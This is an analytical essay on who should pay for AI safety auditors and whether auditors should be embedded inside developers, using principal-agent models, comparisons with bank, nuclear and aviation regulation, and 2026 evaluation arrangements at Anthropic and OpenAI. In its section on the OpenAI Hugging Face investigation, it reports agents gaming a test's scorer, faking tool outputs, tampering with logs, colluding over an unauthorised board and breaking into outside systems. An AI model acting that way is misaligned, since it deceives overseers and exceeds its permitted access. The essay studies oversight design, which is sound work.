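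In a study from the same year, which Duflo and colleagues also cite, Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business of winning ratings work, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. The ratings covered bundles of loans of the kind that failed in the 2008 financial crisis.

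Neither study is an experiment, and rating agencies' work is easier to check than AI auditors' work because people can see whether a bond defaults. If agencies favoured their clients even though later defaults could embarrass them, auditors who assess the risk of rare disasters have less to deter them from doing the same.

Governments responded to such failures mostly by supervising auditors more closely, while still letting clients hire them. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States set up a body to oversee the auditors of public companies. Three former heads of the securities regulator argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to charge up front. This weakens one kind of ratings shopping, because an agency can keep its fee even when the client dislikes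 the rating, but the client can still take its next bond to another agency. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no market in which the audited party didn't hire the auditor directly.

Reputation offers some protection against inaccurate audits. The team found signs that auditors known for accuracy could charge higher prices even in Gujarat, so some plants evidently wanted an honest report. A developer that hopes to sell to hospitals might likewise pay extra for an auditor the hospitals trust, but the developers that most need auditing have the least reason to do so.

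### Who else could pay?

Brundage and colleagues write that at the start of 2026, philanthropy and payments from AI companies funded most organisations that assess AI. They list several other possible sources of money, say there is little evidence about how well any would work, and recommend research rather than a particular funding model. Each of these sources has a drawback that principal-agent models help to identify.

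Having insurers hire the auditors looks attractive because insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. Tirole's theory supports the idea, because it implies that a supervisor that bears the losses from bad work, and can afford to, has no reason to help the worker hide them. But an insurer bears losses only up to the limit of its policy. With a limit of $200 million, a flaw that would do $2 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that would do $200 million. An insurer might also prefer to keep the audit report to itself, because rival insurers could use a published one for free. And if the developer can choose its insurer, it can shop for one that hires undemanding auditors.

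A pool of money run by a regulator is closest to what worked in Gujarat. It cuts the financial tie between developer and auditor, and the regulator can assign auditors and order back-checks. But it depends on the regulator wanting accurate audits and using them. Before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator let audit reports pile up unused, and a government that depends on a developer's models for defence may be reluctant to fund audits that could find problems with them. Random assignment is also harder in AI because evaluators are few and often specialise, for example in deception or biological risks, whereas more than 30 audit firms took part in Gujarat and all measured the same pollutants.

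An industry levy could raise enough money for audits. If developers make 40 releases a year and each audit costs $3 million, the total is $120 million, which is small compared with what the largest developers spend on computing. But developers could still control the money. If their own association hires the auditors, the developers are still jointly the client. If the levy is voluntary and one company contributes a third of it, that company can threaten to withdraw $40 million a year after a report it dislikes. A legally compulsory levy spent by an independent body avoids both problems but needs a legislature willing to create it.

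Business customers could pay too. A thousand customers could fund a $3 million audit for $3,000 each, far less than a careless release might cost them. But anyone can read a public report, so each customer would rather let the others pay. Customers would also want the auditor to concentrate on flaws that hurt them.

Philanthropists have no product to protect, and they can pay for work that benefits people who will never buy anything from a developer. However, their money is limited, and they can change their minds. Some may also have made their fortunes in technology and still own shares in the companies being audited, in which case an auditor they fund would still have a conflict of interest.

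None of these payers can give an auditor access to the developer's next model, so even an evaluator funded entirely by a foundation would still need the developer to let it in. In the earlier example, the threat of losing access was enough by itself to make an effective auditor ineffective, although the developer gave up almost nothing by threatening it. So changing who pays may achieve little unless somebody also protects access. A law could require developers to admit auditors, though in Gujarat about 30% of the plants that seemed to need an audit submitted no report in a given year, even though the regulator could close them for it. Without such a law, a developer could sign a contract that gives an auditor access for, say, three years and doesn't let the developer end the arrangement because of what the auditor publishes.

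## What changes when the auditor works inside the company?

Whether an auditor works inside a company is separate from who pays the auditor. The private auditors in Gujarat spent only about three days a year at each plant, but the plants paid them. Government inspectors work inside American nuclear plants every day, but the government pays them. An AI evaluator could likewise be funded by foundation grants while its staff worked among the developer's engineers, though they would still spend most of their week with the people they were auditing.

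### What an auditor can see from inside

An embedded auditor has to learn the company's systems only once, and can then check each release without negotiating for access. This lowers k, the cost of an examination, and should also raise d, the share of careless releases that an examination catches. In the inspection game's equilibrium, a developer facing an honest auditor is careless with a share k / (d × v) of its releases, where v is what a catch is worth to the auditor. Suppose an external auditor spends $2 million on each examination, catches 40% of careless releases and values each catch at $20 million. The developer will then be careless with 25% of its releases. If an embedded auditor spends $1 million, catches 70% and values each catch the same, that share falls to about 7%.

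The developer can also watch embedded auditors at work, so it has more reason to believe they will keep looking. But it may learn where they don't look. For example, after six months, engineers may have noticed that the auditors read every incident report but never open the training logs.

An embedded auditor may see the plan for a model, whereas an external one usually sees the finished model. Early access can matter even if nobody outside the company reacts to the auditor's reports. In an earlier example, a developer wouldn't pay $30 million to fix a flaw that mainly endangered other companies, because its own expected loss was only about $18 million. If the auditor had raised the problem before training began, when a fix cost $10 million, the developer would have paid for it out of self-interest.

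An auditor inside the company can also watch people work instead of reconstructing what they did. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, concludes that a principal does strictly better by monitoring an agent's actions than by auditing the agent's private information. Her comparison is about what the supervisor observes, not when, but many of a developer's precautions are easy to observe only while they are happening. For example, an auditor who is present can see whether anyone investigates an alert, while six months later the only record may be a log entry marked "resolved".

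Kessler also shows that collusion needn't cost the principal anything if the supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it. Angelucci and Russo (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, explain that the principal can pay for proof of care instead of punishing proof of carelessness. Suppose care costs the developer $40 million, and the auditor has a 50% chance of being able to prove that a careful developer took care. A buyer offers an extra $80 million if there is proof and nothing extra otherwise. A careful developer receives an extra $40 million on average, which covers the cost of care, and a careless one receives nothing extra. Neither has a reason to bribe the auditor to hide evidence, because the only evidence that affects the payment helps the developer. The auditor might demand a favour before showing the proof, but a tiny payment from the buyer for showing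 it removes that temptation.

Unlike the readers of a public report, a government department could write this contract. A hospital could still refuse to buy any model without proof of careful testing.

An auditor's daily presence in the company may matter less than expected. In *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships* (2000), Kessler compares frequent checks with accurate ones and finds that checking more often helps only when someone can falsify the evidence. If the supervisor is honest, or can only hide evidence, the principal should make the checks more accurate instead.

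### When the auditor has only an impression

Much of what an embedded auditor learns is soft information, which others can't verify, such as a sense that managers don't want to hear bad news. In Angelucci and Russo's model, a supervisor who can write whatever she likes is no use if she arrives after the agent has acted. Her report can't change what the agent did, so she and the agent agree on whichever report pays them most, and the principal learns nothing.

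A supervisor who arrives before the agent acts can promise to treat him fairly if he works hard. The principal pays her when the outcome is good, which gives her a reason to make and keep that promise.

Invented numbers put through their formulas show how this works. Suppose care costs the developer $40 million, and a good outcome follows careful work 75% of the time and careless work 25% of the time. The supervisor learns the truth half the time, and secret payments lose half their value in the transfer. Without a supervisor, the principal must promise the developer $80 million for a good outcome, which costs $60 million on average. A self-interested supervisor who arrives late doesn't reduce that cost. If she arrives early, the principal can pay the developer $64 million after a good outcome, or $32 million if she reports carelessness. The principal also pays her $8 million after a good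 outcome, whatever she reports. The average cost falls to $54 million.

The $8 million is just enough to keep the auditor from helping the developer shirk. If the developer takes care, she expects to receive $6 million. If she lets it be careless, she expects only $2 million from the principal, because good outcomes are rarer, and the developer would offer her at most the equivalent of another $4 million, which brings her total to the same $6 million.

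Rewarding good outcomes in AI is difficult because someone has to fund the rewards, and no one outside the company pays them to developers or their auditors. Giving an embedded auditor shares in the company would tie her income to the wrong outcome, since a careless launch can be very profitable.

*On Monitoring Timing in Hierarchies* (Cont, 2001) appears to offer conditional support for embedding a report-only auditor. In its model, the monitor is honest and the principal chooses when to send him. Audits after the event work best when the principal can impose heavy penalties and courts will enforce them. When penalties are weak, as they often are for AI developers, sending the monitor beforehand works better if his information is good. This benefit arises because the principal changes the agent's contract after hearing the early report. An embedded evaluator's early warning is therefore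 useful only if someone with the power to change the plan listens to it, and that person probably works for the developer.

### Favours, loyalties and careers

When an auditor works in the developer's office, the developer can do them small, frequent favours. It can give them a desk near the research team or an early look at a new model, or put in a good word with a future employer. Each favour has an innocent explanation, so less of its value is lost in disguising it. This raises s, the term used in the earlier discussion of collusion for the share of a favour that reaches the auditor.

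Embedding an auditor in the company may reduce the risk that the developer pays the auditor to stop looking. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the principal can ignore this form of collusion when supervision is cheap and likely to produce information. Embedding is supposed to create both conditions.

An auditor can become loyal to the people he audits even if they do him no favours. *A Tale of Two Identities*, a master's thesis by Zaalberg, models a controller who looks for fraud in one unit of an organisation. He detects fraud more easily if he works inside the unit, but he comes to think of himself as a member and reports fraud only if he earns a bonus for doing so. If he works outside the unit, he detects less but wants to report what he finds. In the model, the organisation does better to keep him outside when fraud would be very costly.

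The thesis assumes this change of loyalty without demonstrating it, but there is some evidence for it. Zaalberg cites Ahlawat and Lowe (2004), who found that outsourced internal auditors judged more objectively than in-house ones. Other research she cites suggests that auditors become less objective when they also advise the people they audit. When van Peursem (2004) asked internal auditors about this double role, they acknowledged it but didn't consider it a problem. An embedded evaluator who helps improve a launch plan may later find it hard to criticise the launch.

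Auditors' career prospects also matter, because AI companies want to hire people with their skills. Chiou's *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* shows that a supervisor's career concerns can make collusion worse, and that a principal may respond by not fully revealing the supervisor's performance to a future employer. An evaluation organisation could do something similar by publishing findings under its own name alone. This would give little protection to auditors working inside a developer's office, where everybody knows who raised which concerns.

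The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) must review the working papers of lead examiners who take jobs at banks they examined in the previous 18 months. But the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDIC had no process for learning where departing staff were going. AI evaluation is a small field, so it should be easy to find out where departing evaluators go.

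### When does the embedded auditor deter better?

In the running example, B is $40 million, L is $150 million and there are no false alarms. An external auditor catches 40% of careless releases, and hiding its findings would cost too much. Carelessness therefore costs the developer $60 million on average, which is more than B, so the developer takes care.

An embedded auditor catches 70%, but a share s, one fifth, of what the developer spends on favours reaches the auditor. As before, R is what the auditor would lose by hiding a finding, so the developer must spend at least R / s to get one hidden. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

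| Auditor | d | R | s | What a finding costs the developer | Average cost of carelessness | Does the developer take care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External | 0.4 | High | Low | 150 (published) | 60 | Yes |
| Embedded, little to lose | 0.7 | 10 | 0.2 | 50 (hidden) | 35 | No |
| Embedded, more to lose | 0.7 | 20 | 0.2 | 100 (hidden) | 70 | Yes |
| Embedded, little to lose, more wasteful favours | 0.7 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 (hidden) | 70 | Yes |
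| Embedded, a lot to lose | 0.7 | 30 | 0.2 | 150 (published) | 105 | Yes |

The embedded auditor deters carelessness once R is above about $11 million, and deters it more strongly than the external auditor does once R is above about $17 million. The value of continued access again weakens this deterrence. If access is worth $9 million to an auditor with an R of $20 million, carelessness costs the developer $38.5 million on average, slightly less than the developer gains from it.

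In the same example, with R at $20 million, the embedded auditor deters more than the external one, but the public never sees its findings. If 30% of models have a serious flaw, the chance of a flaw is about 20% after a clean report from the external auditor. It would be 11% after a clean report from an embedded auditor that published everything, but it stays at 30% if the developer hides every bad finding. Embedding could therefore make models safer while making the published reports uninformative.

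### Using both kinds of auditor

In Kofman and Lawarree's model, internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager, while external auditors are expensive but never collude. The best contract in this model may combine an internal auditor with random external audits.

In the running example, an external auditor working alone has to examine two-thirds of releases to deter carelessness. If there is also an embedded auditor with only $10 million to lose, carelessness already costs the developer $35 million on average. The external auditor then has to add only $5 million to that average, which takes examining one release in twelve. A developer with 40 releases would need four external examinations instead of 27. The number might be even lower, because an external audit could expose a finding that the embedded auditor had hidden, and fear of this would raise R.

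This works only if the developer can't predict which releases the external auditor will examine. In Kofman and Lawarree's model, shareholders arrange the audits by contract. At an AI company, somebody outside management would need a contractual right to send in the second auditor. The model also treats internal auditors as free but corruptible and external auditors as costly but honest. This is too simple for AI, where embedded teams are expensive and outside evaluators also depend on the developer for access.

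Zaalberg reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. When her model includes an external auditor, the organisation does best to place its own controller inside the unit, at least if the controller and the auditor find checking equally burdensome and are equally motivated.

However, better information from an insider doesn't always help. In *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing*, Suzuki (2011) also studies an internal auditor who receives only part of any secret payment. If the principal sticks to her original contract, a better-informed auditor brings the output of less able managers closer to the efficient level. If she rewrites the contract whenever the auditor tells her something, better information can push their output further from that level. Managers expect the principal to use what she learns against them, so she must outbid their offers to the auditor more often.

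### Examiners who work inside banks

American bank regulators have used something like embedded auditors for years. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, kept teams of resident examiners permanently at banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Citibank, according to The Fiscal Times' *Key U.S. Regulator Too Cozy with Big Banks* (2013). In 2013 a panel of experts the OCC invited to review its work warned that examiners who stayed at one bank for many years could become stale and too familiar with its middle managers. According to the panel's report, quoted in Martens (2014), working on site gave examiners easier access to managers and information systems, but they talked less to examiners at other banks. The panel recommended moving the resident examiners into shared OCC offices.

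The OCC said it would keep fewer examiners on site at each bank. At the time, about 130 of its 580 large-bank examiners worked in shared space, according to American Banker's *OCC Plans to Rotate Resident Examiners at Large Banks*. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, says examiners are still resident at all of them.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had similar problems. In 2009 it asked a finance professor, David Beim, to find out what its supervisors had done wrong before the financial crisis. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reports that some people told him supervisors deferred too much to banks. "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in," one supervisor said. Senior officials asked Beim to remove the quotation, and he refused.

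The best-known case at the New York Fed, however, doesn't fit the pattern of an embedded examiner who comes to side with the bank. Carmen Segarra, an examiner working inside Goldman Sachs, judged its conflict-of-interest policy inadequate. The New York Fed fired her in 2012 after she refused to retract that view, according to Fortune's *Stung by criticism, Fed will review how it supervises large banks* (2014). She sued over her dismissal and lost. If her account is right, she kept her independence while embedded, and the problem was her superiors. Managers at an AI evaluator could put similar pressure on their staff because they have to negotiate the next access agreement.

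*Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on what examiners learn by being there. The researchers analysed 25,245 examinations of 2,593 American bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. They predicted each company's confidential rating from its earlier ratings, its finances and market data, which explained 70–80% of the variation. They then examined when examiners' ratings differed from the predicted ones.

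Bank examiners departed further from the predicted ratings when they visited the bank. The gap between actual and predicted ratings was 0.027 grades larger for on-site examinations than for off-site ones, a difference equal to 12% of the average gap. The gap was 0.033 grades smaller when the examiner's office was at least 50 miles from the bank. Both differences are small. Visiting widened the gap mainly at privately held banks and had little effect at publicly traded ones, which outsiders already know a lot about.

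A rating that departs from the prediction might reflect private information or bad judgement. Some examiners were consistently tougher than others across banks, but banks responded to unexpectedly tough ratings even after Beyhaghi and colleagues allowed for this. After a rating one grade tougher than predicted, a bank's assets fell by 5.9% and it held more capital. Unexpectedly lenient ratings preceded slightly more bad loans. This is reasonable evidence that examiners learn something useful on site, though it compares visiting with not visiting, and a week's visit differs from working there full-time.

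Banks also have strong reasons to react, because a poor rating can lead regulators to restrict their dividends and mergers. An embedded AI evaluator with the same information but none of that power should expect a weaker response.

### Inspectors who live near the reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began placing resident inspectors at power plants in 1978. Until then, inspectors travelled from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at plants. There are now about 150 resident inspectors, with at least two at each plant. They visit control rooms, read operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, ask employees about safety concerns and check that the plant has fixed known problems. They sometimes come in at night or at weekends, which makes their inspections harder to predict.

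The NRC tries to limit social ties between its inspectors and plant staff. Inspectors usually live near the plant, but the agency discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees. They must disclose any earlier relationships with staff or contractors, and they can't stay at one plant for more than seven years.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) credits on-site inspectors at the Oconee, Browns Ferry and Kewaunee nuclear plants with catching safety problems before they could cause serious events. This praise is somewhat more credible because the group often criticises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The group also describes failures at plants that had on-site inspectors. At one, the owner couldn't staff its emergency teams in time because workers didn't know how to activate the system for calling them in.

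An agency may also discourage its own resident inspectors from finding problems. In 1993 the NRC's inspector general reported that inspectors said they were dissuaded from finding violations, according to *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the advocacy group POGO. The GAO later found unexplained differences between the NRC's regions in how inspectors identified and resolved problems. This evidence doesn't show how much safer resident inspectors make a plant, because every plant has them and there is no group of similar plants without them for comparison.

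Aviation shows what can happen when auditors work inside a company that also pays them. The Federal Aviation Administration lets employees of aircraft makers approve much of the design work on its behalf, while the manufacturers continue to pay their salaries. These employees know the aircraft far better than a visiting official could, but their employer wants it to enter service on time. Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Delegation wasn't the only cause, and we can't infer from one aircraft model how often such arrangements fail. An AI evaluator with outside funding would at least not be employed by the developer.

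### Does moving people around help?

The most direct evidence comes from visiting inspectors. Ball, Siemsen and Shah studied 4,767 US Food and Drug Administration inspections of medical device plants over seven years, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017). An investigator's findings on a first visit predicted later recalls well, but findings on repeat visits were much less informative, Ball explains in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017). Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* reports that the risk of a recall rose by 57% after the same investigator's third audit of a firm.

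Ball suspects that investigators become complacent. The researchers estimate that rotating them could prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20% of the total. This projection could be too high if the agency tends to send the same people back to troubled plants, but a plant's troubles wouldn't by themselves explain why an investigator's findings became less informative. If AI evaluators are similar, a clean report from a team's fourth review of a developer deserves less trust than one from its first.

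Regulators have mostly settled on slow rotation. In its *Summary of Responses to Peer Review Recommendations* (2014), the OCC promised to move large-bank examiners every five years, but only in cities with several large banks. The Federal Reserve also uses five years for comparable staff. In 2026 the GAO again urged the FDIC to rotate its case managers, who oversee a bank's supervision, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. Several examiners had told the GAO that managers overrode their assessments without consulting them or giving adequate reasons. Many case managers don't work at the bank, so keeping auditors off the premises doesn't prevent familiarity.

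The outcome of a bank examination depends partly on which organisation sends the examiner. Many state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a schedule fixed in advance, so tougher examiners aren't sent to worse banks. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare state and federal examiners at the same banks under the same rules, and found that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) also uses the rotation and again finds state examiners more lenient.

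*Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) found that even within one system, who examined a bank partly predicted its rating. If one team always examines Anthropic and another always examines OpenAI, readers can't tell whether a difference between their reports comes from the companies or from the teams. Swapping the teams occasionally would help separate the two.

With slow rotation, teams spend a smaller share of their time learning a developer's systems. If learning them takes three months, that is a quarter of a one-year posting but only 5% of a five-year one. Angelucci and Russo give another reason to avoid short postings: they prevent supervisors from building cooperative relationships as well as corrupt ones. They contrast their view with that of Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2011), who recommend different supervisors before and after an accident. For AI, the two ideas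 are compatible. An evaluator could keep one team inside the company for several years and send another to investigate any serious incident, so that nobody has to judge their own failure to prevent it.

Moving evaluators between AI companies would be harder than moving examiners between banks. There are few frontier developers, and each would worry that an evaluator who had spent three years inside a rival might bring in the rival's secrets, or later leave with the developer's own.

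### Should AI companies have auditors inside?

Supporters of embedding argue that outsiders can't otherwise see how a company trains its models or uses them internally. Customers can test only what the company sells, but a developer may use a stronger model in its own research for months before release, and some models are never released. METR could not have learned from testing a public product that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. The banking results also support the argument, since examiners learned most from visiting the banks that outsiders knew least about.

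However, METR learned about those runs during a temporary review, so deep access doesn't always require an auditor to be permanently based at the company. Employees can also report problems, and the law can require companies to disclose incidents. But these alternatives don't keep an auditor at the company to notice when a launch plan changes, before anyone has decided that there is an incident to disclose.

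The opposing argument is that an embedded auditor lets a developer gain credibility at little expense. Suppose 100 business customers, each paying $150,000 a year, sign up because they have heard that independent auditors work inside the company. The developer gains $15 million a year in sales and pays for desks, laptops and staff time. If it can also influence what the auditors publish, those customers may believe the chance of a serious flaw is 11% when it is 30%.

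This objection is more serious for an AI developer than for a bank or a nuclear plant because the developer can send its auditors away. Throwing them out would at least attract attention, and customers could draw their own conclusions. A developer is more likely to stop inviting auditors to certain meetings, or to take three weeks to answer requests it used to answer in a day. An auditor could make this visible by publishing, every few months, how many requests for access it made, how many the developer refused, and how long the rest took.

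## How do the 2026 audits of AI companies compare with the models?

At least one evaluator, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, has promised to publish a record like this. It is due to spend six weeks inside OpenAI from early December 2026. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the lab will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

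Anthropic and OpenAI made several arrangements with outside evaluators in the second half of 2026. Most have not yet produced a report, so it is too early to check the models' predictions against the results. But the companies and evaluators have described enough of the terms to work out what the models predict.

In every case the developer chose the evaluator. The other terms vary a good deal.

| Evaluator | Developer | What it can examine | Who controls publication |
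|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research (Hugging Face break-in) | OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week | The investigators, after OpenAI's redactions |
| METR | Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | METR, subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic, which must approve publication |
| Accenture and its AI business, Faculty | Anthropic | Planned work on simulated attacks, model behaviour and safeguards | Narrower publication rights than METR's |
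| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Apollo, after OpenAI's redactions |
| METR | OpenAI | One very large training run | METR, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce | OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Transluce, after redactions, but nothing on models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Goodfire, after OpenAI's redactions |

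### Six days with the logs

The Hugging Face investigation came first. OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to study how its agents had behaved. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26.

They found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a hacking test. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents deliberately faked the output of their tools in more than 7% of the transcripts.

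The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, so a model in which the developer pays for silence doesn't fit. OpenAI influenced the investigation mainly through its scope. The agreement covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and the company's plans to fix the problems. Nearly all the data came from July 7 to 13, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's systems continued after July 13.

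Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thinks the compromise probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was. His comments appear in a New York Times report that The Indian Express republished as *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

Suppose an incident lasts nine weeks and three of those weeks contain evidence of serious negligence. An auditor who picks one week at random has a one-in-three chance of finding some of it. A developer that knows where the evidence is can reduce that chance to zero by choosing the week, even if it hands over every document from that week. OpenAI offered a very embarrassing week, which counts against the idea that it was steering the investigators towards something harmless, although the outside world already knew about that week.

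OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, starting on July 29, and then asked them back twice. Cotra said their view of the incident changed "in big ways" over the six days, and that they learned how the agents organised themselves only on the last day. So the detection rate rose with each visit, and OpenAI decided whether to allow another. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team used AI models to analyse them. Wijk found those models "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning.

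The report states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, according to an extract Pacifici (2026) posted under the same title. Such a statement takes little effort to write and makes the report much easier to interpret, though it can't cover material the investigators never saw.

METR and Redwood also acknowledged in a footnote that their work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". The collusion models predict that this dependence will make a report gentler. Their 91-page account of agents tampering with logs doesn't seem gentle, but we can't compare it with what the same people would have written if they hadn't needed to work with the companies again.

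### The argument over publication

On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI and proposed embedded evaluators as a first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access".

The negotiations that followed were harder. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A later Reuters story, carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, explains that the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. For example, the amount of computing power used for a training run would interest a rival, but it also helps an evaluator judge how capable the next model will be.

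METR publicly proposed its own terms on October 14, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It had accepted weaker terms earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, when the participating companies approved which non-public information it could disclose.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Someone familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more open. Publicity may have helped, but Reuters had reported the dispute only that week, which left little time to rewrite a contract.

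### METR, SecureBio and Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The top tier, whose only member so far is METR, adds access close to an employee's.

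Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to the French technology site Clubic. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify it. METR also separates this team from its staff who work with Anthropic on other projects.

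In the principal-agent models' terms, METR should have a high detection rate at Anthropic and a low cost for each new examination. It can report on the company's practices and incidents as well as its AI models. If Anthropic redacts too much, METR can tell readers so without revealing what was removed.

METR says it takes no money from the leading AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. In August 2026 it reported that donors had committed about $71 million in six months. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a finding METR had hidden would leak, and that donors would then withdraw the equivalent of the whole $71 million. Hiding the finding would cost METR about $14 million on average. That is slightly more than the roughly $11 million an embedded auditor had to stand to lose in the earlier example to deter carelessness. If continued access to Anthropic were worth more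 than about $3 million to METR, its net loss from hiding the finding would fall below that threshold. The calculation leaves out conscience, which may matter more than the donations or the access.

Some critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also doubt METR's independence because METR and Anthropic both have ties to the AI safety movement. In the models' terms, they are worried about capture rather than collusion. It isn't obvious how a shared outlook would affect METR's audits. People who fear AI have a strong motive to find dangerous flaws. But if METR and Anthropic worry about the same few dangers, METR is more likely to miss what Anthropic has missed.

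Given these terms, the models predict that METR will find more problems at Anthropic than evaluators find at OpenAI, and that more of what it finds will become public, even if Anthropic is no more careless than OpenAI.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish the review. Anthropic weakened this veto by announcing the review, since readers can notice if nothing is published, but there is no deadline to tell them when to start worrying. Anthropic has also let SecureBio publish a pilot review of an earlier risk report.

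Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. A developer can sensibly start new evaluators on narrow terms to learn whether they can keep secrets and do the work. But this also makes SecureBio's future access depend on Anthropic's opinion of the review. The collusion models predict that an evaluator will be most tempted to soften its findings while waiting for such a decision.

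Accenture is the least financially independent of the evaluators. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially, but it is paying Accenture directly for the first phase of the work, and Accenture is also a business partner. Anthropic thinks government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay instead.

Suppose Accenture expects to earn $100 million from its other work with Anthropic, and believes a harsh report would add ten percentage points to the chance of losing it. Publishing the report would cost Accenture $10 million on average, even if nobody at Anthropic mentioned the subject. But Accenture also has a reputation to protect with thousands of other clients, and could easily lose more than $10 million if it were caught hiding a finding. The models predict softer reports only if the chance of getting caught is small.

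### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI named its four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have much less access than an employee, as Transluce says in its own announcement. Boise State Public Radio reported that OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

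Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, has the most elaborate audit terms. Six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether it would show in the models' reasoning.

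According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable. The same rule applies to redactions, which may cover the evidence behind a conclusion and so turn hard (verifiable) information into soft (unverifiable) information.

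The rules on conversations are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions, according to terms quoted in the newsletter thezvi.

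This resembles Baliga's scheme for soft information, except that Baliga's buyer pays neither the supplier nor the auditor if they disagree. OpenAI's only penalty for declining to confirm a statement is whatever readers infer from the refusal. As with redactions, they can infer less if OpenAI also refuses to confirm many harmless statements, perhaps on its lawyers' advice.

The rule about unapproved employees could greatly lower the detection rate. Suppose ten engineers know about a flaw, and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an auditor in private. The auditor has an 89% chance of hearing about it from at least one of them. If the engineers know that the company will learn of the conversation, and each one's chance of speaking falls to 2%, the auditor's chance falls to 18%. The real figures could be quite different, but the auditor is less likely to hear about a flaw whenever engineers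 are less willing to talk without privacy.

METR's work at OpenAI is much narrower than its work at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which OpenAI acknowledges is less than METR had proposed. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities, so it can follow suspicious signs, as Gujarat's regulator did when it chose which plants to visit. Readers could learn a fair amount about this training run from a clean report, but almost nothing about the next one. METR and OpenAI also hope to agree on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, following the one they completed in October.

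Transluce will check whether OpenAI's own alignment tests can detect problems such as deception. It accepts no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Transluce will examine at least one model that is for internal use only, and it can't publish anything about that model. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, so the committee is the only possible principal for the internal model. The committee can delay a model's release, but that power is less useful when OpenAI never intended to release the model.

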